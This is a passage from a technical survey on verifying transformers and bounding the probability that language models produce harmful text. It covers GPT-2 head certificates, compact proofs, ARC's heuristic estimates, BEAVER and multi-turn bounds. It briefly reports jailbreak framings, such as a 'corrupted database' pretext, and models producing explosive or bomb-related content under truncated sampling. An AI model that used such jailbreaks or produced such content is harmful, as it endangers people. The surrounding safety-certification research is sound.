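The linear-bound and zonotope methods above bound one operation at a time and then combine the results. The combined bound can be very loose when the operations share inputs. For example, if a point (x, y) lies in the disc of radius 1 around the origin, the largest value of x² + y² is 1, but a verifier that bounds each square separately gets 1 + 1 = 2.

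Choosing better slopes can't fix this. A line that lies above x² at both x = −1 and x = 1 is at least 1 at x = 0. The same is true for y², so at the center of the disc, where x² + y² is zero, the two lines add up to at least 2. With a hundred variables in a ball, the true maximum is still 1, but the separate bounds add up to 100.

Layer normalization contains such a sum of squares because it computes the variance of a token's entries. Each token in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 768 entries. Ataei calculates that bounding each entry separately gives 767 times the true maximum of the part of the variance that is quadratic in the perturbation.

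Ataei's own method bounds a whole head jointly. It introduces a variable for each product of two quantities and requires the table of these products to be positive semidefinite, a condition that every table of real products satisfies. In the disc example, the variables X and Y stand for x² and y², and the bound is exact because the disc supplies the constraint X + Y ≤ 1. The method treats products of attention weights and token changes in the same way, which preserves the connection between where the head attends and what it reads there. For the softmax, it uses the exponential curve as a lower bound and a chord as an upper bound.

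Ataei proves that halving a small perturbation cuts this certificate's gap to about a quarter but only halves the distance the output can move. The certificate therefore becomes more accurate relative to that movement as the perturbation shrinks.

### GPT-2 small, one head at a time

Ataei compared the joint method with CROWN on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small (12 blocks of 12 heads). The query was the fifth token of each of five short prompts, so each head attended to five tokens. Each token's vector could move in any direction by a small fraction of its length. The table gives each bound's median overshoot as a percentage of the range over which the head's result could move.

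| Size of change | CROWN | CROWN with optimized slopes | Joint certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

With the query fixed, CROWN's gap was four to five times as large as the joint certificate's at every size tested. With a varying query, as in the table, it was typically 8 times as large for the smallest change and 22 times as large for the largest. The joint certificate was tighter in all 5,760 comparisons. Giving the slope optimizer up to 500 iterations made almost no difference, as the disc example suggests.

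The joint certificate is much slower than CROWN, however. With a varying query, it took a median of 22 seconds per case, while CROWN took at most 0.02 seconds. With nine tokens in view, it took 115 seconds, and with 13 it took more than six minutes.

The perturbations are also tiny. GPT-2's attention is so sensitive that a 1 percent change in the tokens is already large for a verifier. In the median case at that size, at least one attention weight had a certified upper bound about 14 times its lower bound. Ataei found that the joint certificate is most accurate below about 0.4 percent.

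The main limitation is that each certificate covers a single head. It assumes that the head's normalized input tokens lie in a given region, then bounds one number in the head's output. It doesn't cover the layer normalization before the head or the rest of the network after it, so it doesn't show that GPT-2's next word stays the same.

Connecting the heads would require tight bounds on whole blocks. To measure how loose CROWN's bounds on a block are, Ataei changed one token at the block's input and subtracted the block's linear response, leaving only the nonlinear part. The theory of separate maxima predicted that CROWN would overestimate this part by a median factor of 140. For the smaller perturbations, CROWN's bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times looser than predicted.

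### Complete transformers in the competition

Other verifiers handle complete transformers, but only very small ones. The vision transformers in the VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark have two or three layers, three attention heads per layer and at most 76,000 parameters. The two-layer model divides each CIFAR-10 image into four patches and classifies 59.78 percent of ordinary test images correctly. The three-layer model uses 16 patches and classifies 62.21 percent correctly, while larger classifiers reach 95 percent.

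The design also replaces layer normalization, one of the hardest operations to bound in a standard transformer, with batch normalization. After training, batch normalization multiplies each value by one constant and adds another, which linear bounds represent exactly.

The property is that no change of up to 1/255 per color value alters the label. The designers removed images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, as well as images that a CROWN-like method could verify easily, and kept 100 for each model. Ladner and colleagues report the number of proofs that each tool found within 100 seconds per image:

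| Tool | Proved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

ACT's perfect score needs confirmation because the benchmark contains almost no known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks, and on the CIFAR-100 photographs it proved 35 properties while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 127. Unless someone checks ACT's proofs independently, 123 is the safer estimate of what verifiers can do.

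### The distance to deployed language models

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight language model from 2024, has 126 layers, 405 billion parameters and a context of about 128,000 tokens. The deeper of the competition's two image models has three layers and processes 16 patches. Llama has 42 times as many layers as that model and can process about 8,000 times as many tokens. It has over five million times as many parameters as either image model.

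The parameter count is probably the least serious of these differences, since VGG-16 was easy to verify despite its many parameters. Depth matters more because every layer receives the overestimates of the layers before it. Context length matters because each token adds a key and value that can vary.

On a GPT-2 head, the table of products in Ataei's method has 193 rows for every token in view. That comes to 2,509 rows for 13 tokens, but 128,000 tokens would need almost 25 million rows and about 600 trillion entries. Ataei describes a version that splits the table into many small ones, whose total size grows only in proportion to the context. This version keeps the same theoretical guarantee on the gap, but nobody has yet measured how much precision it loses in practice.

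The developers of NeuralSAT have also begun work on larger language models in *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026). The competition's sentence classification benchmark, however, leaves the language model out of the proof. A transformer called Sentence-BERT first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifiers analyze only a small network with 128 hidden units that reads a 30-number version of that list. Their proofs apply to a region of possible lists but don't establish which sentences Sentence-BERT will place in that region.

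## Using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to tighten its certificate

The verifiers described so far apply the same rules to every network with a given architecture. They use the weights but no explanation of what the weights do, and such an explanation can help a great deal. In the earlier 20-layer example where interval arithmetic failed, every second layer undoes the one before it, and anyone who notices this can write down the exact range.

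Mechanistic interpretability researchers reverse-engineer a trained network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow. A proof that uses this algorithm might be shorter than one that ignores it, or might give a tighter bound for the same amount of computation.

### Compact proofs for a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention head and no other nonlinear part. They trained 151 of these models, which average 99.92 percent accuracy. They wrote 102 proof strategies, each computing a guaranteed lower bound on a model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. They estimate a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound.

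These certificates cover the whole input space, whereas most of the earlier ones cover a small region around one input. But the whole-space certificates bound an average, so a guarantee of 95 percent still allows more than 800,000 wrong answers. A safety property that allows no violations would need a guarantee of 100 percent.

The models all learned roughly the same algorithm. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. The weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one, so a number ten below the maximum gets about 1/230,000 of the maximum's weight.

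The table gives the average results for four of the strategies.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs of numbers, with regrouped terms | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs of numbers, without regrouping | 2 million | 34.9% |

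The second strategy relies mainly on the architecture. Once the last number is fixed, the score of each number depends only on that number, apart from small effects of position. Multiplying the condition for a correct answer by the softmax's denominator then gives a sum with one term per number, as with the fixed queries in the last section. For the sequence (a, b, m, q), where m is the maximum, this sum is the average of the sums for (a, a, m, q) and (b, b, m, q), so if the model gets both of those right, it also gets (a, b, m, q) right. The proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst order for each.

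Checking only pairs requires knowing what the head learned. Since small numbers get so little attention, the proof can treat them all alike and assume the worst about what the head copies from them.

Regrouping uses similar knowledge. Suppose the proof needs a lower bound on y + (z/10 − y), with y between 0 and 10 and z between −1 and 1. Bounding the two terms separately gives 0 − 10.1 = −10.1, because it sets y to 0 in the first term and to 10 in the second. Someone who knows that the second term hardly depends on z can move its average over z, which is −y, into the first term. The terms are then 0 and z/10, and the bound is −0.1, which is exact. In the transformers, regrouping doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation, which is good evidence that knowing the mechanism can tighten a bound.

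Gross and colleagues studied short proofs that replace the table of attention scores with a simplified version. The guarantee was tighter for models that the simplification fit better. They could not shorten the part of the proof that covers copying, and they suspect this is because they don't fully understand how the weights implement copying. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, with a tighter bound indicating accuracy and a shorter proof indicating simplicity. It also cites later work by Jaburi and colleagues (2025) that uses the method.

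### Noise that no explanation covers

The shorter proofs lose accuracy because the explanation does not cover the whole network. The table of attention scores is the product of several weight matrices, and a single pattern accounts for nearly all of it. That pattern's singular value, which measures its strength, is about 7,800, while the next largest is about 13. Replacing the table with its main pattern therefore causes little error.

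A still shorter proof would simplify the matrices before multiplying them. Each simplification leaves a small remainder, and a proof that uses only the sizes of the remainders has to allow for the worst way they could combine. Gross and colleagues found that this worst-case error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guaranteed accuracy drops to almost nothing.

For example, if 1,024 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their total is typically around 32, but the worst case is 1,024. Proving that the errors largely cancel requires either computing the sum, which makes the proof long again, or finding a reason why they must. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists. Their models also have no layer normalization or feedforward layers, so a standard transformer would have many more places where such errors could build up.

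### Certifying the mechanism itself

Interpretability researchers usually identify what a head does by watching it on particular inputs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to certify that the behavior persists when every entry of every token's vector can change by up to ε. They consider three properties:

- **Top-k stability:** the same k tokens receive the most attention.
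- **Evidence mass:** the total attention on some chosen tokens stays above a threshold.
- **Entropy:** a measure of how evenly the head spreads its attention stays within a computed range.

The method uses polynomial zonotopes with added constraints, such as requiring attention weights to sum to 1. Suppose there are three weights, with ranges of 0.4 to 0.7, 0.1 to 0.45, and 0.25 to 0.4. The ranges alone allow the second weight to be 0.45 while the first is 0.4. But since the first is at least 0.4 and the third is at least 0.25, the second can be at most 0.35 if they sum to 1, so the first is always larger than the second. To identify the single most attended token, the method can skip the softmax and compare the scores directly, because the token with the highest score also has the highest weight.

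Zhang and colleagues applied the method to two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier labeled both as duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, the certified results for top-1 stability were very different:

| Head | Attends to the duplicate on the original sentence | Certified, ε = 0.0005 | Certified, ε = 0.001 | Certified, ε = 0.002 |
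|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

The heads already differ on the original sentences, so Zhang and colleagues overstate their case when they say that inspecting single inputs can't reveal this gap. The 1.7 percent also measures only how often a proof was found, and failing to find one doesn't show that a head's attention actually moves. The result for head 0.10 is more informative, but the input changes it covers are tiny. In BERT-tiny, a smaller model they tested, even the two closest words in the vocabulary are 0.030 apart, so none of these values of ε covers replacing one word with another.

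A stable head isn't necessarily useful. In a model with 1,218 parameters and two heads per layer, the head whose attention was certifiably stable was the one the model could do without. Over 20 training runs, removing heads based on the certificates left 84.5 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 78.5 percent for a standard gradient-based method.

For later layers, Zhang and colleagues approximate all the preceding layers by a linear function around the original input and add an error term. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, they certified top-1 stability for 41.1 percent of queries at ε = 0.0005, compared with 10.7 percent using intervals and 0.8 percent using CROWN. Sampling and attacks found no violation for 90.9 percent of queries, so no sound method could certify more than that. The test used only three texts, and each took about 2,700 seconds.

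### Why the deeper certificates are not proofs

Zhang and colleagues call all their certificates sound, but the error term for later layers comes from sampling. A sound error term would have to cover the largest change in the network's gradient anywhere in the input region. They compute the change at 30 points, take the largest value, add a correction for variation between the points, and multiply by a safety factor, but the true maximum could still exceed the result.

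An estimate of this kind has already failed once. To certify that GPT-2 small's next word stays the same, Zhang and colleagues sampled how far the network's final hidden state moves and multiplied the result by 1.5. An attack then changed the predicted word in two certified cases. They raised the factor to 2, which reduced the share of cases certified at ε = 0.002 from 54 to 40 percent. They found no further counterexamples for GPT-2, but adjusting the factor until known failures disappear is a form of testing and doesn't prove that no others exist.

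They also derive an error bound that needs no sampling. On a small four-layer transformer, this bound is roughly 75 to 2,000 times larger than the sampled estimate. An estimate far below a valid upper bound may also be far below the true error, so the gap isn't evidence that the estimate is safe, although they treat it as such.

Some reported numbers are hard to reconcile with soundness even in the first layer, where the method uses no sampled error term. For evidence mass in GPT-2 small at ε = 0.005, the method certified 85.4 percent of queries, but only 44.8 percent survived sampling and attacks. Unless the two calculations tested different conditions, at least 40 percent of queries have both a certificate and a counterexample. The comparison of the two heads is about top-1 stability, and the first-layer GPT-2 results for that property show no such conflict. Still, someone should check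 the implementation independently before anyone relies on its certificates.

### Estimates in place of proofs

Both projects have trouble with the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues assume the worst about it, which makes their bound too loose to be useful. Zhang and colleagues sample it instead, so their result is not a proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, thinks provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks and proposes replacing them with estimates.

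ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives two reasons why proofs about networks are hard. First, a proof must bound every way the network's parts could interact, including ways unrelated to the behavior in question. Second, it is often very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although everyone expects it.

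A heuristic explanation gives a best guess by assuming that the only structure is what someone has pointed out. For the frequency of a digit in π, the guess is 1/10. Unlike a proof, it can be revised if someone finds a pattern. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduced the idea of an algorithm that makes such estimates, but left finding a satisfactory one as an open problem. ARC later tried the approach on one of the models that find the largest of four numbers. The estimates were much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved lower bounds were.

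ARC grades explanations by how much surprise they leave, measured in bits. Its example is an eight-input logic circuit that outputs "true" in all 256 cases. With no explanation, each output is as uncertain as a coin flip, so the surprise is 256 bits. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes one bit and raises the chance of "true" to 3/4, for a total of 1 + 256 log₂(4/3) ≈ 107 bits. A full explanation, that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half, takes 23 bits to describe and leaves no surprise. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* objects that this scores explanations someone already has, and doesn't show how heuristic arguments would help anyone understand a system better.

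This approach gives up the guarantee. ARC's *Competing with sampling* considers a catastrophe that requires three conditions to hold together, each with probability one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small to measure by sampling. If they always occur together, it is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. Without a proof of independence, a sound method could prove only an upper bound of 10⁻⁶.

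The difference between a sound verifier and a heuristic estimator matters most when a network has hidden behavior. If a sound verifier can't rule out that behavior, it returns "unknown", whereas a heuristic estimator that has missed the relevant structure may return a reassuringly small number. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that cryptographic obfuscation could make a finished network's structure impossible to find. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms.

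### What ARC has shown since

ARC currently aims to estimate a network's average output by reasoning from its weights, at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that achieves this for multilayer perceptrons (ordinary fully connected networks) with random weights. The algorithm describes the distribution of values in each layer by its means, covariances and, optionally, higher-order statistics called cumulants, and computes each layer's description from the previous one.

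This resembles the way a verifier propagates a shape through a network, but the algorithm drops the higher-order terms without bounding them. The theorem guarantees a small error only on average over random weights, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular network.

In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient when there were four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, its typical error was under 30 percent. Sampling with similar computation would allow only 5,695 runs and would usually see no such event.

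Trained networks are much harder because training creates the kind of structure that the algorithm assumes is absent. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They say the method would not work well throughout training because its guarantees hold only for random weights. ARC plans to supply the estimator with a description of the learned structure, but the same ARC researcher writes that they don't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

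In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano says the plan depends on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior by training, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives at about 10 percent.

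## Bounding the probability that a language model produces harmful text

The verifiers in the earlier sections enclose everything a network can output and check whether the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set. Chatbots and agents usually pick their words at random from probabilities that a language model computes. In that case the enclosure always overlaps the unsafe set, and tighter bounds don't help.

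The model writes one token at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A softmax never outputs zero, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too, even for a bomb recipe in reply to a request for a poem. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the model can produce any of more than 10¹⁶⁵ texts of 32 tokens. The tightest sound over-approximation of the model's possible outputs is therefore the set of all texts. The claim that the model never produces harmful text is false, so no sound verifier can prove it.

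The claim can become true if the software that picks tokens ignores unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so each prompt has only one response, and running the model once is enough to check it.

Truncated sampling is harder to check, because with k = 20 there are still about 4 × 10⁴¹ possible texts of 32 tokens, and some of them may be harmful. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case, in which the researchers asked Microsoft's Phi-4 model about making an explosive and kept only the ten most probable tokens at each step. The meaningless token "IAA" had a very low probability but was consistently among the top ten. When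 it was sampled, the model went on to name chemicals on the researchers' forbidden list.

A more useful question is how probable a harmful response is.

### How BEAVER bounds the probability

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt satisfies a specification. The specification is a judge, a program that reads a complete response and always returns the same verdict on the same text. (A later section discusses whether a judge captures harm.) If μ(s) is the probability of response s, the quantity to bound is

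P = Σ μ(s), summed over every response s that the judge accepts.

BEAVER builds a tree of partial responses in which each branch adds one token. A response is complete when the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. At first the tree has a single unresolved leaf, the empty text, with probability 1. BEAVER then repeats these steps:

1. Take the most probable unresolved leaf.
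2. If it is a complete response, give it to the judge and record the verdict.
3. If it is incomplete, run the model on it once and replace it with one new leaf for each possible next token.

The lower bound on P is the total probability of the responses that the judge has accepted. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those it has rejected. Each expansion divides a leaf's probability among its replacements, so the leaves' probabilities always add up to 1, and the gap between the bounds equals the total probability of the unresolved leaves. BEAVER stops when no unresolved leaf is more probable than a chosen tolerance ε, or when it has reached its limit on model runs, and the bounds are valid whenever it stops.

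A toy model has three tokens, A, B and "end". Its first token is A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and "end" with probability 0.1. After A, the next token is "end" with probability 0.9, and after B, it is "end" with probability 0.8. The judge rejects any text that contains B.

| Leaf | Probability | Action | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty text, unfinished | 1 | expand | 0 | 1 |
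| A, unfinished | 0.6 | expand | 0 | 1 |
| A, end | 0.54 | accept | 0.54 | 1 |
| B, unfinished | 0.3 | expand | 0.54 | 1 |
| B, end | 0.24 | reject | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| empty text, end | 0.1 | accept | 0.64 | 0.76 |

After three expansions, P lies between 0.64 and 0.76. The remaining 0.12 belongs to longer texts, half of which start with A and half with B.

BEAVER can do better here because no continuation can remove the B. If it also checks partial responses, it can reject everything that starts with B at once. The upper bound is then 0.7, and the calculation needs only two expansions.

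BEAVER also uses branch and bound, but it doesn't relax the network. It runs the model on actual text and gets the probabilities directly, so it avoids the difficult step of bounding the products in attention. A larger model makes each run slower but doesn't loosen the bounds. But the certificate covers only a single prompt, whereas the verifiers in earlier sections cover whole regions of inputs.

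Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can reach a given tolerance ε with fewer model runs than BEAVER. Every such method has to expand all partial responses with a probability above ε, and BEAVER expands only those. At each length, fewer than 1/ε partial responses can be that probable, so BEAVER needs at most 32,000 runs for a limit of 32 tokens and a tolerance of 0.001.

To save memory, BEAVER stores at most 500 of the possible next tokens at each expansion and counts the probability of the rest as unresolved, which keeps the bounds sound. Rounding is a bigger concern for soundness because BEAVER's proof takes the model's probabilities as exact, whereas DeepZ and DeepPoly round their bounds outward to allow for rounding errors. The probabilities that the model's server returns vary slightly between runs, and repeating the experiment changed between 3 and 6 of the 300 verdicts.

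### How many prompts BEAVER certified as safe

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. In the privacy task, the prompt lists five names with email addresses, and the model completes a sixth. The judge rejects any response that contains one of 3,294 real addresses from the Enron email archive. In the coding task, the model continues a C or C++ file from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure, and pattern-matching rules check the result. In the toxicity task, the model finishes a provocative sentence, and a classifier called Detoxify scores the text.

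Each task had 300 prompts. All of them included instructions meant to get around the model's safety training, such as telling it that it is restoring a corrupted database. A prompt counts as safe if P is at least 0.9 and risky if P is lower, so a "safe" prompt may still produce a bad response one time in ten. These are the totals for all five models:

| Task | Length limit | Risky | Safe | Unresolved |
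|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 |
| Secure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 |

BEAVER certified 1,073 of the 4,500 cases (24 percent) as safe, most of them in the task with the shortest responses. On toxicity, two Qwen3 models accounted for 216 of the 218 safe verdicts. Because the prompts were adversarial, many of the risky verdicts reflect bad behavior by the models. The unresolved cases reflect the limits of the method, and they make up 46 percent of the secure code cases.

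For comparison, Wadhwa and colleagues gave the same budget to a verifier that draws random responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones, which also gives sound bounds. BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as this sampler on toxicity and 1.2 times as many on secure code. On privacy, the two certified almost the same number, but the sampler needed 13 times as many model runs.

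The large difference on toxicity probably comes from the tree and the early check, not from the order of the search. The sampler judged only complete responses, so each toxic one lowered its upper bound slightly, whereas BEAVER could reject a whole branch at the first toxic word. When Wadhwa and colleagues let BEAVER choose its leaves at random, the number of toxicity prompts it certified as risky barely changed (283 instead of 281 for the Gemma model), but it needed 2.4 times as many runs.

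A certificate also depends on how the software picks tokens. This table gives the results for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 prompts per task:

| Decoding | Secure code: risky / safe / unresolved | Toxicity: risky / safe / unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 103 / 53 / 144 | 52 / 144 / 104 |
| Top 20 tokens, top-p 0.8, temperature 0.7 | 102 / 189 / 9 | 45 / 234 / 21 |
| Greedy | 85 / 215 / 0 | 31 / 269 / 0 |

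A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the more likely tokens. This concentrates the probability on fewer texts, which settles most of the undecided cases, usually as safe.

A verdict for one row may not hold for another, though. Suppose a model has one harmful one-word answer with probability 0.08 and 92 harmless ones with probability 0.01 each. Under full sampling the prompt is safe, with P = 0.92, but greedy decoding gives the harmful answer every time.

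### Why long responses are out of reach

Proving a prompt risky is easier than proving it safe. A risky verdict requires finding bad responses with a total probability of just over 0.1, and the early check can count whole branches at once. A safe verdict requires finding good responses with a total probability of 0.9, and each one has to be complete, since a response that starts out harmless can become harmful later.

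Harmless responses also come in many wordings. Suppose no token ever has a probability above 0.9. Then no 16-token text has a probability above 0.19, and no 32-token text has a probability above 0.034. At 1,000 tokens, the limit is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, so a safe verdict would require more than 10⁴⁵ complete responses.

Lowering the tolerance helps only a little. On the coding task with Qwen3-4B, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the number of safe verdicts from 24 to 93, but the average number of model runs per prompt rose from 219 to 6,126.

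Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and the chain is far too long for the tree to cover. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts and bounded the probability of harm only in the answer that followed each chain. A certificate for one chain is little evidence about the others. With a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, nine of the ten coding prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others.

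Reading a model's chain of thought isn't enough to rule out an insecure answer either. The judge passed the draft code in 164 of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's chains, but BEAVER certified the answer as risky in 80 of those cases. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft stopped just before the insecure line.

### Proving that harm is possible

Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree, but only for harmful responses. They compute the average difference between the model's activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses, then expand the partial responses that lie furthest in that harmful direction and are still reasonably probable. The total probability of the harmful responses they find is a lower bound on the true probability of harm. The bound stays sound even if the direction is useless, because the search then only finds fewer of the harmful responses.

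Guided search can reveal harm that ordinary sampling misses. In one test, Llama 3.2 3B answered a request for help with a bomb, again with only the ten most probable tokens available at each step. Ordinary sampling generated about 1,000 tokens and found no harmful response, which gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 0 to 5.2 percent for the probability of harm. With the same number of tokens, guided search proved that the probability was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷, or about one response in 2.4 million.

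Some of the proved lower bounds are too small to matter, with one as low as 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The method is also weak when harm is common. For Llama 3.1 8B, sampling at temperature 1 from the top ten tokens gave an estimated 8.6 percent probability of a forbidden answer to a question about bank robbery, with a lower confidence limit of 2.4 percent. For the same setup, the guided search proved a lower bound of only 4 × 10⁻⁹.

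Because the method gives no upper bound on the probability of harm, it can never certify a prompt as safe. Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented it and found that it also certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, it certified 20 of 50 prompts, compared with BEAVER's 47. However, that test set the threshold at a 10 percent probability of harm, and the method is more useful for much rarer events.

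### Sampling prompts as well as responses

A deployed model receives many different prompts, so several researchers bound its average behavior over a distribution of prompts. They draw prompts at random, run the model, have a judge pass or fail each response, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval, for the probability that a response passes. If all n responses pass, the lower end of the 95 percent interval is 0.025^(1/n). With 50 samples this is 0.93, and a lower bound of 0.9999 would take about 37,000 samples.

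The approach needs no access to the weights, so it also works on closed models. In *QuaCer-C* (2024), Chaudhary, Jain and Singh used it to bound how often a model answers questions correctly, and they applied it to medical questions in *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026). *Lumos* (2025) provides a language for writing such specifications, and one of its examples checks whether a vision model correctly identifies when a car should brake in the rain.

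*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLMCert-B, which applies the method to social bias. Each sample is a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, preceded by a random prefix. Some prefixes mix and alter known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. On one dataset, 99.9 percent of GPT-4's responses were unbiased when the prefix was a well-known jailbreak, unchanged. With random variations of that jailbreak, the average interval for the probability of an unbiased response was 0.80 to 0.96. The bias judge for this dataset agreed with people in only 76 percent of cases.

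These certificates differ from BEAVER's in two ways. First, they hold with a chosen level of confidence, so a 95 percent interval can miss the true value in up to 1 case in 20. Second, they describe an average over the distribution. If 1 percent of the prompts always make a model produce harmful text and the rest never do, its average safety is 99 percent, but an attacker who knows which prompts work succeeds every time. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which develops statistical certificates for imperfect judges, warns against relying too heavily on such certificates in high-stakes settings without other safeguards.

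Wadhwa and colleagues combine the two approaches by running BEAVER on each sampled prompt. For every model they tested, at least 42 percent of the adversarial contexts in the privacy task are risky, with 95 percent confidence. They give the same figure for all three tasks in their introduction, but in their detailed results the lowest bounds are 27 percent for secure code and 14 percent for toxicity. The upper ends of their confidence intervals aren't upper bounds on the true share of risky prompts, because BEAVER leaves some prompts unresolved.

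| Method | What it bounds | Guarantee | Can it show safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER | chance of an acceptable response to one prompt | certain, given exact probabilities | yes, for short responses |
| Nazeri and colleagues | chance of a harmful response to one prompt, from below | certain, given exact probabilities | no |
| QuaCer-C, LLMCert-B | chance of a good response to a random prompt | holds with a chosen confidence | only on average |
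| BEAVER on sampled prompts | share of prompts that BEAVER finds risky | holds with a chosen confidence | no |

### Why per-step bounds run out

An agent may call its model thousands of times in one task. Suppose the probability of a violation is at most 0.0001 for each call. The probability of at least one violation during the run is then at most the sum of these bounds. After 10,000 calls the sum reaches 1, which is uninformative as a bound because no probability exceeds 1.

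The guarantee improves slightly under the stronger assumption that the bound holds at each step after every possible violation-free history. The chance of a run with no violation is then at least 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Under the same assumption, BEAVER's threshold of 0.9 would guarantee only about a 35 percent chance of no violation after ten steps. Adding the bounds would guarantee a 99 percent chance over 10,000 steps only if the limit per step were one in a million.

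Even that calculation assumes too much, because BEAVER certifies one prompt at a time. An agent's prompt at each step contains its earlier outputs and its tools' results, so each possible history needs its own certificate.

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) study the same problem in conversations. If each turn is safe with probability at least 0.95, the lower bound on the probability that the whole conversation is safe falls to 0.60 after 10 turns, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. They prove that this decline is unavoidable without further assumptions, using the example of a system that draws a fresh state at every turn, so its failures are independent and the bound is exact.

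Two proposed assumptions might slow the guarantee's decline. One groups similar conversation states and bounds the risk of moving between groups. In a numerical example, this raises the guarantee after 20 turns from 12 to 24 percent.

Under the other assumption, called safety persistence, each turn has probability at least β of being safe and also keeping most of the current distance from the unsafe states. This means β can't be larger than the true p, the worst-case probability that a turn is safe. Liu and colleagues say the assumption improves the guarantee after k turns from pᵏ to βᵏ when β is larger than p, which can't happen with the true p. They also estimate β by sampling in their experiments, and the formal guarantee covers only small changes to a reference message, such as edits of up to five characters.

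Sampling entire runs avoids the accumulation. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) treat a whole conversation as one sample and check whether any response is catastrophic. They draw sequences of questions from a graph that links related questions. In one version, the questions move closer to a harmful goal after the model answers and further from it after the model refuses. For the worst model, the lower bound on the probability of a catastrophic response reached 70 percent.

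The same statistical method could support a safety claim about agents. About 37,000 complete runs without a violation would show, with 95 percent confidence, that at most one run in 10,000 contains a violation, regardless of the number of steps per run. The claim would hold only for tasks drawn from the same distribution as the test tasks, so it wouldn't cover tasks chosen by an attacker.

The inductive invariants in the section on closed loops avoid this accumulation because no step can leave the safe set. A sampled language model can't meet that condition by itself, but a separate program that blocks forbidden actions can enforce it whatever the model writes.

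## Certifying an agent while treating its language model as unknown

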